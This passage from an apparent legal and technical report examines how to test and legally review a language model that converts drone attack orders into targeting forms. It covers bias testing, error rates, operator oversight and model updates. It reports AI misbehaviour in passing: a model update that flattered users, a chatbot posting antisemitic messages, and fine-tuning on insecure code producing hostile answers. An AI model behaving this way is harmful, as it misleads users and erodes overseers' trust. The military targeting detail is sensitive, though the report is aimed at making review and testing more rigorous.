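| Language | The list of protected sites gives some names only in Arabic script | The model does not match a clinic to the order and leaves it out |
| Name of a place | Maps spell one town Deir ez-Zor, Deir al-Zor or Dayr az-Zawr | The search area moves to a different place |
| Description | The order mentions a car "next to the armed men at the wedding" | The model enters "military vehicle" |
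| Operator's phrasing | "Half eight" means 8:30 in Britain, but German speakers say *halb acht* for 7:30 | The attack may start an hour early |
| Operator's accent | Transcription software turns "fifteen" into "fifty" | The area becomes much too large |

Part of the cause is the training data. A model has usually processed far more text about some languages and places than about others, and the text also contains the prejudices of the people who wrote it. Other causes lie outside the model. If the army's map shows every church but few mosques, the system will protect churches better than mosques even if the model has no bias.

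Errors caused by the operator's accent need a different legal analysis. They harm people other than the operator, so they do not amount to adverse distinction against civilians. They still matter if soldiers with that accent serve mostly in one unit, because everyone living in that unit's area then faces a higher risk.

### What experiments have measured

The nuclear experiments by Jensen and colleagues and by Touchent showed that recent models' responses vary with country and language. Those experiments measured strategic advice, which can justifiably differ between countries, whereas an order to stay away from a clinic means the same thing in any village.

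The best-known results on names and dialects come from older models. In 2024 Hofmann and colleagues asked several models to sentence a hypothetical murderer based on a short text the defendant had written. The models chose the death penalty in about 28 per cent of cases when the text was in African American English and 23 per cent when it was in standard American English. That year, OpenAI researchers changed only the user's name in requests to ChatGPT. They found harmful stereotypes in about one in 1,000 responses on average, and in up to one in 100 in the worst cases.

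Speech recognition has shown larger gaps. In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from five large companies and found that the systems got 35 per cent of words wrong for black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers. Transcription has improved a great deal since then, so these figures are too old to apply to current systems.

None of these experiments involved a targeting form, and there appears to be no public measurement of unequal errors on one. The experiments are a good reason to test the tasking component, but not a basis for predicting the result.

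### The group-swap test

Suppose an order reads "Destroy the rocket launcher north of the village. Keep at least 500 metres away from the church." The testers make a second version, changing only "church" to "mosque", and update the map and the list of protected sites to match. The law protects both buildings equally, so the two forms should contain the same zone to avoid. If the model leaves out the zone around the mosque more often across many such scenarios, the change of word has caused the difference.

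SIPRI describes four criteria from human rights law for deciding whether a distinction is arbitrary: it puts people at a disadvantage, others are in a relevantly similar situation, it depends on a characteristic such as race or sex, and it has no objective and reasonable justification. The swap procedure addresses the first three, leaving a lawyer to judge only the justification. A swap changes only the characteristic and keeps the situation the same, and counting harmful errors measures the disadvantage.

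Several precautions make the result more reliable:

- Testers should also make a swap that does not change the group, such as "chapel" for "church". Any rewording can affect a language model, and this control shows how much of the difference has nothing to do with religion.
- Each group needs many names. A test with a single village name from each language could merely reveal that one of the two names is hard to spell.
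- If the temperature is above zero, every version needs the same number of repeated runs, and testers should average the results within each scenario before comparing groups.
- The people who score the forms should not know which group a form belongs to. Software can replace the names with neutral labels first.
- Testers should compare only legally relevant failures, since harmless differences between the forms disadvantage nobody.

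Some markers are hard to change on their own. Translating an order into another language changes every word, and dialects differ in grammar as well as vocabulary. Testers can ask two independent translators to confirm that the meaning is the same, but they cannot attribute a difference in the results to any one word.

A swap test can also miss unequal errors caused by something outside the language model, such as an incomplete map. If testers add both villages to the map before swapping their names, the test may find no difference. In the field, the minority's villages might be missing from the map, and orders near them would then fail much more often. Testers therefore also need to compare failure rates on realistic orders from each area, using the map as it is in the field. This comparison measures the risk that people in each area face, and the swap test helps to find the cause of any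 difference.

### How many cases the comparison needs

Small differences between rare failures are hard to detect. Suppose the component fails on 1 per cent of orders for one group and 2 per cent for another. Testers usually want at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a difference, which statisticians call 80 per cent power, and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when the two rates are equal. With failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of independent cases needed in each group is approximately

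$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.0295}{0.0001} \approx 2{,}300$$

The figure 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The number rises quickly as failures become rarer, even if one rate is still twice the other:

| Failure rates to tell apart | Independent cases per group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
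| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.01% and 0.02% | 235,000 |

Ten repetitions of one order do not count as ten cases. A team that uses only 300 orders per group would detect a difference between error rates of 1 and 2 per cent less than one time in five. If such a team reports "no significant difference", the reviewer should not accept this as evidence that the rates are equal.

The swap test can reduce the work because each scenario serves both groups. Testers compare the groups using only the scenarios where one version fails and the other does not. About 800 scenarios are enough in the most favourable case, where every scenario that fails with "church" also fails with "mosque" and a further 1 per cent fail only with "mosque". If the failures of the two versions are unrelated, pairing reduces the number very little and testers still need about 2,300 scenarios. At the 15 minutes per scenario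 assumed earlier, 2,300 scenarios would take a lawyer and an officer about 575 hours each.

A component fit for use should fail in far fewer than 1 per cent of orders, so comparing failure rates directly is impractical. One alternative is to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to wrong entries. If replacing "church" with "mosque" raises the probability of an empty avoidance field from 2 to 20 per cent, this is a warning sign even if the component, at temperature zero, has not failed in either version. Testers need far fewer scenarios to detect such differences than to detect differences in actual failures.

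Testers can also set the same maximum failure rate for every group and test each group against it, rather than comparing groups with each other. Showing that a group's rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent orders without a failure, while detecting a doubling from one in 1,000 to one in 500 takes 23,500 per group. Testing against a maximum also more directly helps the reviewer decide whether the component is safe enough to use near these people.

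### Choosing the groups and finding the data

An army has to decide which groups in an enemy population to compare, possibly in a country it knows little about. Steene and Jenks mention race, colour, national origin, religion and sex. The SIPRI study adds age, disability, class, language and culture. Combining all of these would produce thousands of groups, most with no plausible connection to the component's errors.

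Testers can keep the list manageable by starting from the text the component receives. The tasking component receives place names, types of building and descriptions of people, but not anyone's skin colour or income, so the sensible groups are speakers of the local languages, users of different religious buildings, and residents of well-mapped and poorly mapped areas. People who know the region should check the list, because an outsider may not notice that two spellings of a name belong to different communities. A tool that summarises informants' reports about individuals would need a much longer list.

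Comparing many groups also raises the chance of finding a difference that isn't real. If testers compare nine groups with a tenth and there are no real differences, they have roughly a one in three chance of at least one false alarm. They can require stronger evidence for each comparison, but then they need about 3,900 cases per group instead of 2,300 to distinguish a 1 per cent error rate from a 2 per cent one. They need fewer cases if they name the two or three most worrying comparisons in advance and use the rest only to identify possible differences for a second test.

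Data on the local population may be scarce or out of date. According to the SIPRI study, the share of people with disabilities can rise from around 16 per cent in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent during a conflict. Bruun and Bo (2025) point out in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* that a more representative data set may require more surveillance of the people it is meant to protect.

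This dilemma is serious for a system that has to recognise people, but much less so for the tasking component, because testers can invent the scenarios and take place names from public maps without using personal data. Experts consulted for the SIPRI study also favoured smaller training sets tailored to the area of use, partly because users can find biases in them more easily. The supplier of a general-purpose language model trains it long before anyone knows where it will be used, so an army that buys one cannot tailor the training set and can only test the finished model on local material.

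### Fairness measures that conflict

Equal treatment has several definitions, which can be incompatible. For example, a headquarters assistant might flag buildings as possible military targets in two districts. In both, it flags 90 per cent of the military buildings and 1 per cent of the civilian ones. The districts differ only in how many military buildings they contain.

| | District A | District B |
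|---|---|---|
| Military buildings | 100 | 20 |
| Civilian buildings | 900 | 980 |
| Military buildings flagged | 90 | 18 |
| Civilian buildings flagged | 9 | about 10 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 9% | 35% |

The assistant's errors are equal in one sense, because a civilian building in either district has a 1 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged. But a flag in District B is almost four times as likely to be wrong as one in District A, so an officer should not trust them equally. Engineers would have to cut the wrong flags in District B from about ten to two to make its flags as reliable as District A's, while still finding 90 per cent of the military buildings. A civilian building in District A would then be more than five times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in District B.

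Better engineering can remove this conflict only by removing the errors. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, and separately Chouldechova, proved in 2016 that such measures cannot all be equal across groups when the groups' underlying rates differ and the system makes errors.

The law gives some guidance on which measure to use. Whoever decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target building is military, and therefore needs to know how often flags in its district are wrong. In District B, a flag should lead to more checking before anyone acts on it. The reviewer is judging the tool rather than a single attack, and so also needs to know the share of civilian buildings that it wrongly flags. The two figures need not be combined, and the reviewer should not accept a report that gives only a "fairness score".

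This problem mostly does not arise for the tasking component, because it does not estimate whether a building is military, and an order usually has a right answer regardless of how many military objects are in the area. The main figure to compare across groups is the share of orders on which the component makes a legally relevant error.

### The objection that the law does not ask for equal errors

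Some lawyers will object, with some justification, that the law of war protects civilians from unlawful attacks but does not guarantee them equal error rates. If the component fails on one order in 1,000 near one group and one in 500 near another, engineers could equalise the rates by making it worse for the first group. That would endanger more civilians, and no rule of distinction or precaution would support it. Error rates can also be equal across groups and still be far too high.

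The objection is a good argument against requiring strict equality between groups, but there is still reason to test for differences. An error that occurs mainly in one group's villages is systematic, and once testers have found it, the army can foresee that it will happen again. If the fix is easy, such as adding alternative spellings to the map search, the duty to take feasible precautions is a strong reason to make it, even if the component is already within its error limit for both groups.

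Most of the experts SIPRI consulted wanted to restrict AI-enabled autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, because judging human behaviour leaves more room for bias. That would include a rocket launcher but not a house that fighters use as a command post. Testers with a limited budget should therefore spend more of it testing orders that depend on what people in an area appear to be doing than orders to attack a launcher in open country.

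A reasonable standard would require the tasking component to stay below the maximum failure rate for every group the testers named in advance, with enough cases to support that claim. If the component meets the limit but clearly fails more often for one group, the standard would also require the engineers to look for the cause and either correct it or explain why they cannot correct it without creating more errors elsewhere.

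## Writing the finding: conditions, technical limits and the operator's check

The reviewer now has a failure rate for the tasking component across all orders, and separate rates for cancellations, abbreviated orders and each group of villages. Some may be within the limit and others above it. In the legal finding, the reviewer has to turn these rates into instructions on who may use the component, where and against what.

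### Approval with conditions

Buchan thinks a review should also guide commanders on how to use a complex technology lawfully. A reviewer who answers only yes or no leaves the commander to discover the component's weaknesses during an operation. Australian reviewers can instead find that use of a weapon is "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations", and then list those considerations.

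The word "considerations" leaves it unclear whether a commander must obey an item or only think about it. Buchan's examples include both binding and advisory items. A reviewer should prohibit forces from using an autonomous incendiary weapon except against structures or vehicles with nobody present. For Where's Daddy?, the Israeli system that tracks people to their homes, the reviewer should require a careful assessment of collateral damage before each attack. The reviewer should also remind commanders of possible precautions, such as waiting until fewer civilians are nearby, but leave the decision to them. A finding on a language model should mark each item as binding or advisory, because an officer in a hurry may treat an unmarked list as advice.

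If technical experts cannot satisfy the reviewer that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure, Buchan suggests stricter conditions: purely defensive use, stable and predictable environments, or direct human control at all times. If these are impossible or inadequate, forces may not be able to use the system at all. The condition of a stable and predictable environment is hard to apply to a language model, because its environment consists partly of text. Software that checks every order should enforce any conditions about wording, and the commander's checklist should contain only things a commander can observe, such as the weather.

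Approval with conditions does not oblige anyone to field the component. As Goussac and Liivoja explain in their article for the Lieber Institute, a finding that a system's normal use is unlawful should override all other advice. After a finding of "lawful under conditions", the decision-maker may also consider technical, operational or ethical advice, and may decide that the conditions make the component too slow to be worth having.

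### What technical limits remove and what they leave

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices. It concluded that existing methods cannot support broad claims about how AI agents will behave in the field, but that mature methods could support narrower claims, such as those about limits that software enforces while the system runs. Agents that plan and use tools are harder to test than a model that fills in a form, but the same reasoning applies to the tasking component. It is much easier to show that the drones never receive a search area outside a boundary than to show that the model always picks the right target, because a short conventional program enforces the boundary.

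| Condition | Failure it removes | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Order template with a menu for the target type | The model changes the target type | The operator picks the wrong type, or the model misreads the rest of the order |
| Output restricted to a permitted format | Missing fields and invented target types | A permitted value that is wrong |
| Program that rejects tasks outside approved areas or target lists | A search area in another district | The wrong village inside the approved area |
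| Refusal of ambiguous orders | A guess between two bridges | Ambiguity that nobody detects |
| Use only in certain places or against certain types of target | Errors in crowded cities | Errors in the permitted places, where civilians may also be present |

Restricting the output can hide an error. Before the software selects each token, it sets to zero the probability of every token that would break the format and scales up the rest. Suppose the operator orders an attack on a "radar van", which is not a permitted target type. Without the restriction, the model would enter "radar van" with a probability of 90 per cent, "vehicle" with 6, "truck" with 3 and "rocket launcher" with 1. (These numbers are invented, and each entry is again a single token.) The restriction removes "radar van", and the other probabilities become 60, 30 and 10 per cent.

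Suppose a model would write "radar van" as the target, but its output is restricted to a list of permitted values that doesn't include that term. At temperature zero, it enters "vehicle" instead, and the form passes every format check despite naming the wrong target. Without the restriction, the checking program would have rejected "radar van" and the operator would have noticed. The list should therefore include "none of these", which stops the task, and testers should check that the model uses this option when no other value fits.

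The army can also shorten the list. If the drones may not attack anything classed only as a "vehicle" or "truck", the model cannot turn an order about a rocket launcher into an attack on every car near the bridge. It may still confuse a launcher with a radar, but both are military objects. An operator who wants to attack an ordinary truck then has to give the order in another way.

Fixed templates work best for the fields where an error is most dangerous. For example, the operator can choose the target type from a menu and still describe the place freely. If the army does not want a menu, a simple program can compare the words of the order with the form, and return the form if the order mentions a rocket launcher and the target type is something else. This check would miss nicknames for the launcher. It would also wrongly return the form for the order "Ignore the rocket launcher and hit the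 radar", though that would only cause a delay.

The program that enforces boundaries relies on data that may be out of date. It can keep the drones 500 metres from every clinic on the list of protected sites, but not from a clinic that opened last week and is not yet listed. Limiting where the drones may be used has the same weakness, since a family fleeing a city may camp in desert that the reviewer considered empty.

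Each refusal takes up the operator's attention. If the component asks a question about 10 per cent of 5,000 orders, it interrupts operators 500 times, and they may start to click on the first answer. Testers should therefore report how often the component asks about ambiguous orders and how often it asks about clear ones.

### How much the operator's confirmation adds

After these checks, the operator still has to confirm the task. Suppose the component makes an error in 1 per cent of orders. If operators catch 80 per cent of the errors, 0.2 per cent of orders lead to a faulty task. If the errors look plausible and operators catch only 30 per cent, the figure rises to 0.7 per cent. Over 5,000 orders, that means 35 faulty tasks instead of 10.

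The catch rate also determines how reliable the model has to be. The earlier limit of one failure in 10,000 orders assumed that operators catch 90 per cent of failures. If they catch only 30 per cent, the limit has to tighten to one failure in 70,000 orders to keep the expected number of faulty tasks the same. Testers would then need about 210,000 orders without a failure, instead of 30,000.

The closest experiment with a language model comes from medicine. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors 16 skin-disease questions each. The doctors first answered alone. They then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. On average, their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

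The doctors were much worse at resisting the model's errors when those errors looked right. In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. The doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one source seemed to support it. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supporting sources at random, so the sources may not have caused the difference. Some wrong answers may have been more convincing for other reasons.

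An operator has an easier task than these doctors in one respect, because the operator wrote the order and only has to compare it with the form. Military experiments are also more encouraging, although they did not test language models. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 West Point cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seconds. The cadets then received advice that they believed came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The comparison group was 702 young people with some university education, from nine countries, who had done the same task three years earlier. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer themselves, the estimated probability of following wrong AI advice, based on a statistical model, was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

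Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is probably too high. The 516 trials they counted for the cadets roughly match the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. Excessive distrust can still be deadly. The researchers cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the ship's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian. An operator could similarly delete a zone around a clinic because they believed the model had made it up.

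In the cadet experiment, participants changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when they believed that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they believed that testing was still under way. Trusting a tested system more is reasonable, but a reviewer should worry that a favourable legal review may itself make operators less likely to question the form.

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants were averse to the algorithm, especially when they expected high collateral damage. They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, but this difference disappeared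 when the information was more detailed. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports no evidence of over-reliance but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The Israeli result is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever a machine recommends. But a lower approval rate does not show that people reject the recommendations they should reject. Explanations make soldiers more willing to approve strikes, which is good only if they do this mainly for correct recommendations. The doctors' experience with sources suggests that they may not.

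None of these experiments reproduces a long shift in which nearly every form is correct. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who keep approving requests from AI agents stop paying close attention, and that long use of automation erodes the skills they need to supervise it. They argue from earlier research, much of it about office work and programming, but the concern applies to an operator who has just confirmed 500 correct forms.

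Feedback may help. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who learned the right answer after each question soon adjusted their reliance to the model's accuracy. The researchers expected this to be harder without feedback, which drone units usually lack because it may take weeks to find out what a strike hit. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) reports that users who relied less on wrong answers tended to read the task carefully first and check the model's response. These users may simply be more careful people, but putting the original order next to the form would take little effort. The software could also make the operator enter the target type before it shows the model's choice, then compare the two.

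### Testing operators and component together

The reviewer cannot assume that operators catch errors at the same rate as doctors or cadets. Measuring the component and its operators separately can also mislead. Suppose that 1 per cent of forms contain an error. Half of the errors are obvious, and operators catch 80 per cent of them. The other half are plausible, and operators catch 30 per cent of them. Operators therefore catch 55 per cent of all errors, and 0.45 per cent of orders lead to a faulty task.

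The army then adds a program that stops 90 per cent of the obvious errors but none of the plausible ones. The share of forms with an error falls to 0.55 per cent, and 0.36 per cent of orders contain faulty tasks. An engineer who assumed that operators would still catch 55 per cent of errors would have predicted about 0.25 per cent. The program has removed most of the errors that operators were good at catching, so their catch rate has fallen to about 35 per cent, although they are working just as carefully as before.

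Testers must therefore test the operators and the component together, with every technical limit switched on. Real errors are too rare, so testers have to plant some, preferably errors that the component made in earlier tests and the other checks missed. About 100 planted errors are enough to measure the catch rate to within 10 percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if operators differ a lot in skill. If one form in 100 contains an error, 40 operators would each have to check about 250 forms, which takes less than an hour and a half at 20 seconds per form. Planting an error in every fifth form would be quicker, but it would keep the operators unusually alert.

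Testers should also record how many correct forms the operators reject, and repeat part of the test at the end of a long shift. Once the system is in use, the army can still plant occasional errors to give operators feedback that they don't get in war. The software must stop a planted task before it reaches the drones.

### Evidence from the supplier

Besides the details for the configuration record, the reviewer should ask the supplier for:

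- the result of each relevant test, with the number of different prompts and the number of runs;
- failures that other customers have reported, as far as the supplier may disclose them;
- a description of any training to refuse violent requests, which could make the model leave parts of an attack order out of the form;
- the terms of use, and the names of everyone who can change the model.

Besides trade secrets and fear of liability, Goussac and Liivoja list classification and a shortage of technical expertise among reviewers as obstacles to getting such evidence. A supplier that wants to keep its weights secret can still let the army run its own tests on a sealed copy. Fear of liability is harder to overcome, because a written list of known failures could later help someone sue the supplier. Classification can also keep information from the supplier, since the army cannot show the orders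 that failed to engineers who lack security clearance. A reviewer without technical help may receive all the data and still misread them.

An army that does not write access to test data into the contract before it pays may have no right to the data later. Australian Department of Defence rules similarly depend on contract terms. They require the department's personnel to involve its lawyers in the study, development, acquisition or adoption of new or materially modified weapons, but the duty extends to people engaged under a contract only if the contract says so.

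A supplier's assurance that its product is lawful cannot replace the state's own review. Buchan quotes a warning that sellers may make "impressive assertions concerning accuracy, effects, or even legality" that turn out to be wrong. Even an honest and careful supplier may not know which drones the army will connect, how old the map is or which treaties bind the state. The army may also combine the component with a method of warfare that the supplier never considered. Britain conducts its own review even of equipment that another state's forces already use. The supplier's test data are still valuable as evidence, as long as the reviewer draws the legal conclusion independently.

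If the supplier refuses to share evidence and the army cannot produce it through its own tests, the reviewer should narrow the approval or withhold it.

### A finding for the tasking component

The finding below is invented. It limits the number of orders, which is unusual. The limit follows from the formula for the acceptable failure rate, under which weaker evidence can still justify use on a smaller scale. The army can ask for a higher limit after more testing.

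| Part | Text of the finding |
|---|---|
| Decision | Use of the tasking component is generally lawful under the binding conditions below. Forces may not use it outside them. |
| Subject | The configuration in the attached record. The approval lapses if a material change occurs. |
| Expected use | Trained operators write orders in English to observe or attack rocket launchers and military radars in open country. |
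| Tests of the component | Testers ran 6,000 different exercise orders, half with place names from each of the region's two languages, and found no legally relevant failure. For each language, this supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. |
| Tests with operators | With all software limits on, 40 operators caught 70 of 100 planted errors. To allow for chance, the reviewer assumes a catch rate of 60 per cent. |
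| Accepted risk | The deputy defence minister has accepted in writing an expected 0.05 faulty tasks. This permits 125 orders, since 125 × 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.05. |
| Binding conditions, enforced by software | The drones accept only the two approved target types. The operator chooses the type from a menu. The program rejects any search area outside the commander's boundary or within 500 metres of a listed protected site, and any attack before the commander's start time. The component returns an order if the map search finds more than one matching place. |
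| Binding conditions for the commander | Staff update the list of protected sites within 24 hours before each attack. The search area contains only one object of the ordered type, as far as current intelligence shows. Operators cancel attacks with the stop button and never through the model. |
| Advice to the commander | The model most often came close to an error when orders were abbreviated. Operators should write place names in full and change over every two hours. |
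| Outside this finding | Other target types, cities, orders in other languages, and the drones' image recognition, which has its own review. The commander still judges proportionality before each attack. |
| Supplier's evidence | The supplier provided test results but no training data. The army ran all the tests above on its own machines and did not rely on the supplier's legal opinion. |
| Suspension | If a faulty task reaches the drones, all units stop using the component until the reviewer has examined the log. |

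## Deciding when a model update needs a new review

The hypothetical finding for the tasking component lapses if there is a material change, but it does not define that term. The army needs a definition before the first update arrives, which may be within weeks. Counting every edit would keep the component under review permanently, but counting only new functions would let the army replace the entire language model without a new review.

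### When a changed weapon counts as new

Buchan argues that an existing weapon becomes "new" under Article 36 when it undergoes a material change, which reviewers have to judge case by case. Software that passively defends a state's own networks needs another review if engineers modify it to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks. A drone made smaller and lighter to save fuel doesn't need another review, because it still functions in the same way.

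Buchan therefore rejects continuous review throughout a weapon's life. By contrast, the Australian defence department's 2024 guide extends the legal review of autonomous weapons from inception through acquisition to "in-service use".

The disagreement matters less for a language model than for a system that keeps learning, because a language model usually changes in distinct updates that a reviewer can examine. But lifelong review has a clear advantage in catching small changes that add up. If each monthly update raises the failure rate by 10 per cent, no single update looks material, yet after a year the rate has more than tripled ($1.1^{12} \approx 3.1$). Buchan's approach can also catch this if the reviewer compares each version with the last one that passed a legal review, rather than with the version just before it.

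Britain has no explicit threshold for when a change requires a new review. Its defence ministry stated in 2016 that "any change" in a system's use or capability leads to further review. The ICRC's 2006 guide also covers weapons modified after passing a review, which taken literally would include weapons with only cosmetic changes.

Cyber weapons raised the same problem earlier, because armed forces often tailor them to one target and modify them frequently. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano recommend borrowing a standard from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential but non-binding work by legal experts on cyber operations. The standard requires a new review for "significant changes" but not for minor ones that leave a tool's operational effects unchanged. Vestner and Borgesano concede that the boundary is hard to draw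 in practice. They also point to Germany, which reviews cyber tools alongside the planning of each operation. That works for a tool built for one operation, but if hundreds of units use the same tasking component, hundreds of legal advisers would have to assess the same update.

The Tallinn standard depends on somebody being able to tell which changes are minor. The programmers of a cyber tool usually know what new code is meant to do and can often predict its effects. With a language model, the army has to test a change to find out whether it is minor, so the testing has to come before the legal classification.

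A change should count as material if it could invalidate a fact on which the finding relied. Replacing the language model meets this test because the reviewer approved the component partly for its measured failure rate, and the new model's rate is unknown. If function were the only criterion, the replacement would seem as immaterial as making the drone lighter, since the new model still turns orders into forms. The broader test keeps Buchan's threshold and still exempts the lighter drone, unless its weight mattered to the finding.

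A review can also become outdated even if the weapon has not changed. Buchan holds that a state must conduct a new review when its obligations under international law change, for example because it has joined a treaty on autonomous weapons.

### What the American rules require after a change

Colonel Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough describe the US Army's practice in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. The Pentagon's law of war directive requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons. Under the Army's rules, a field modification invalidates the original legal opinion if it substantially changes the weapon's intended use or anticipated effects. A new language model doesn't change the intended use. But if it makes the weapon attack the wrong target more often, Army lawyers could and should treat that as a change in anticipated effects.

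Directive 3000.09 has a separate rule for autonomous weapons that have passed senior review. The 2023 text requires a new senior review for a modified version if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved version, so that it falls outside the original approval.

The Department of Defense does not define "system algorithms" in the directive, so the term could be read to mean that two language models with different weights use the same algorithm. A rule that ignored the weights would miss most of what an update can change, because the weights largely determine which target type appears on the form.

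The wording of the first approval may matter even more. Approval of "a language model that converts orders into tasks" covers almost any replacement, while approval of one exact configuration covers hardly any. A programme office that expects monthly updates has a strong incentive to ask for the broad wording, because otherwise it may have to go back to several of the Pentagon's most senior officials for each update.

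The rule does not apply to the tasking component while it is semi-autonomous, since it never needed senior review. But a change can make a semi-autonomous weapon autonomous, sometimes without any new software. Tan cites Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. In 2023 the company's chief executive said an operator still decides whether to attack. A different operating procedure could remove that decision. The directive requires combatant commanders to ensure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in this way without specific approval. Removing the operator's confirmation from the tasking component would be such a change.

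The duty to test after a change also covers semi-autonomous weapons. After a weapon passes its initial operational test, any further change requires tests to ensure that it has not degraded critical safety features. Testers should use automated tools whenever feasible, and must identify any new "operating states". The Pentagon's director of operational testing can order extra tests for each new or revised state. Changes to the "state transition matrix" may require another operational test of the whole system.

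### Why a language model's states cannot be listed

The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". A state transition matrix describes the system's ability to move from one state to another. Engineers can write down both the states and the matrix for conventional flight software. A simplified drone might have four states, and the table shows whether it can move directly from the state in each row to the state in each column.

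| From | To waiting | To searching | To attacking | To returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | – | Yes | No | No |
| Searching | No | – | Yes | Yes |
| Attacking | No | No | – | Yes |
| Returning | Yes | No | No | – |

If an update allows the drone to resume its search after an attack, the entry for moving from attacking to searching changes from "no" to "yes", so the testers know which new behaviour to examine.

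Engineers could describe the tasking component in the same way, as waiting for an order, generating a form or waiting for confirmation. The description would be accurate, but it would not change if the army replaced the language model, so the testers would find no new operating states and no change in the matrix.

A more useful description would have to include everything that determines the next form, which means the whole context. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible contexts that are only 1,000 tokens long is

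$$100{,}000^{1000} = 10^{5000}$$

The matrix would need a row and a column for each of these contexts. Most are gibberish, but even the sensible ones are far too many to list.

Testers could reduce the number by grouping contexts into kinds of order and forms into kinds of result. But the directive's matrix concerns what a system is able to do. When a model samples at random without further restrictions, the formula for its token probabilities never gives exactly zero, so any order could in principle lead to any target type. Every entry would be "yes" before and after the update, even if the update raised the chance of entering "vehicle" for a rocket launcher from 0.1 to 5 per cent. At temperature zero, each exact context leads to only one form, but testers would again have to list the contexts to use this fact.

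The matrix can still be useful if testers replace "yes" and "no" with frequencies. Each row would be a kind of order, such as a cancellation, and the columns would give the share of correct forms, wrong targets, dropped restrictions and questions to the operator. The testers could then compare the shares before and after an update. Unlike the drone's matrix, this table would summarise a sample of orders rather than list everything the component can do, so it can miss a new kind of error.

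### How updates have changed behaviour

In the best-known early study of updates, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The later version's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84 to 51 per cent. The share of its programs that ran without editing had fallen from 52 to 10 per cent, largely because it had started to add formatting marks around the code. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of ability. They were right, but a change in behaviour alone could still cause an army's checking program to reject most forms.

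These models are long obsolete, and the percentages don't apply to current ones. More recent cases are useful mainly because they involve different parts of the configuration.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for flattery. A regression test can have the same gap, since it only measures the failures that somebody thought to include.

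Changing a model's instructions can also have large effects. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages, including praise of Hitler. The company blamed instructions added in a software update, not the underlying language model.

In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that Anthropic used to run Claude degraded some of its answers. One of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English text. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting. A reviewer who checked only the model's name and weights would have missed all three faults.

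Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can change a model's behaviour on tasks unrelated to those examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original never did. The training data were deliberately bad, so ordinary fine-tuning may be less dangerous, but a retest should still cover more than the kind of order that the engineers wanted to improve.

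Dutta and colleagues reported in 2024 that compressing a model could leave its accuracy nearly unchanged while changing many individual answers, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. A compressed tasking component could therefore have the same average failure rate as the original but fail on orders about villages instead of orders about open country.

Updates can also remove failures, as GPT-6 Astra's result in OpenAI's test of authorised targets showed, so keeping an old model in service is not always the cautious choice. There appears to be no public study of how an update affects errors on a targeting form.

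### Which changes need which review

An army can respond to a change at three levels. In an equivalence check, engineers rerun stored orders and confirm that the forms are identical. In a regression test, they run a large set of orders on both versions, and a lawyer examines the forms that differ. In a new legal review, testers measure the failure rate again with new orders, repeat the tests with operators, and send the results to the reviewer for a new finding.

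| Change | Minimum response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New model or newly trained weights | New legal review | The measured failure rate belongs to the old weights |
| Fine-tuning | New legal review | It can affect orders unlike the training examples |
| Edited instructions | Regression test | The edit becomes part of the context for every order |
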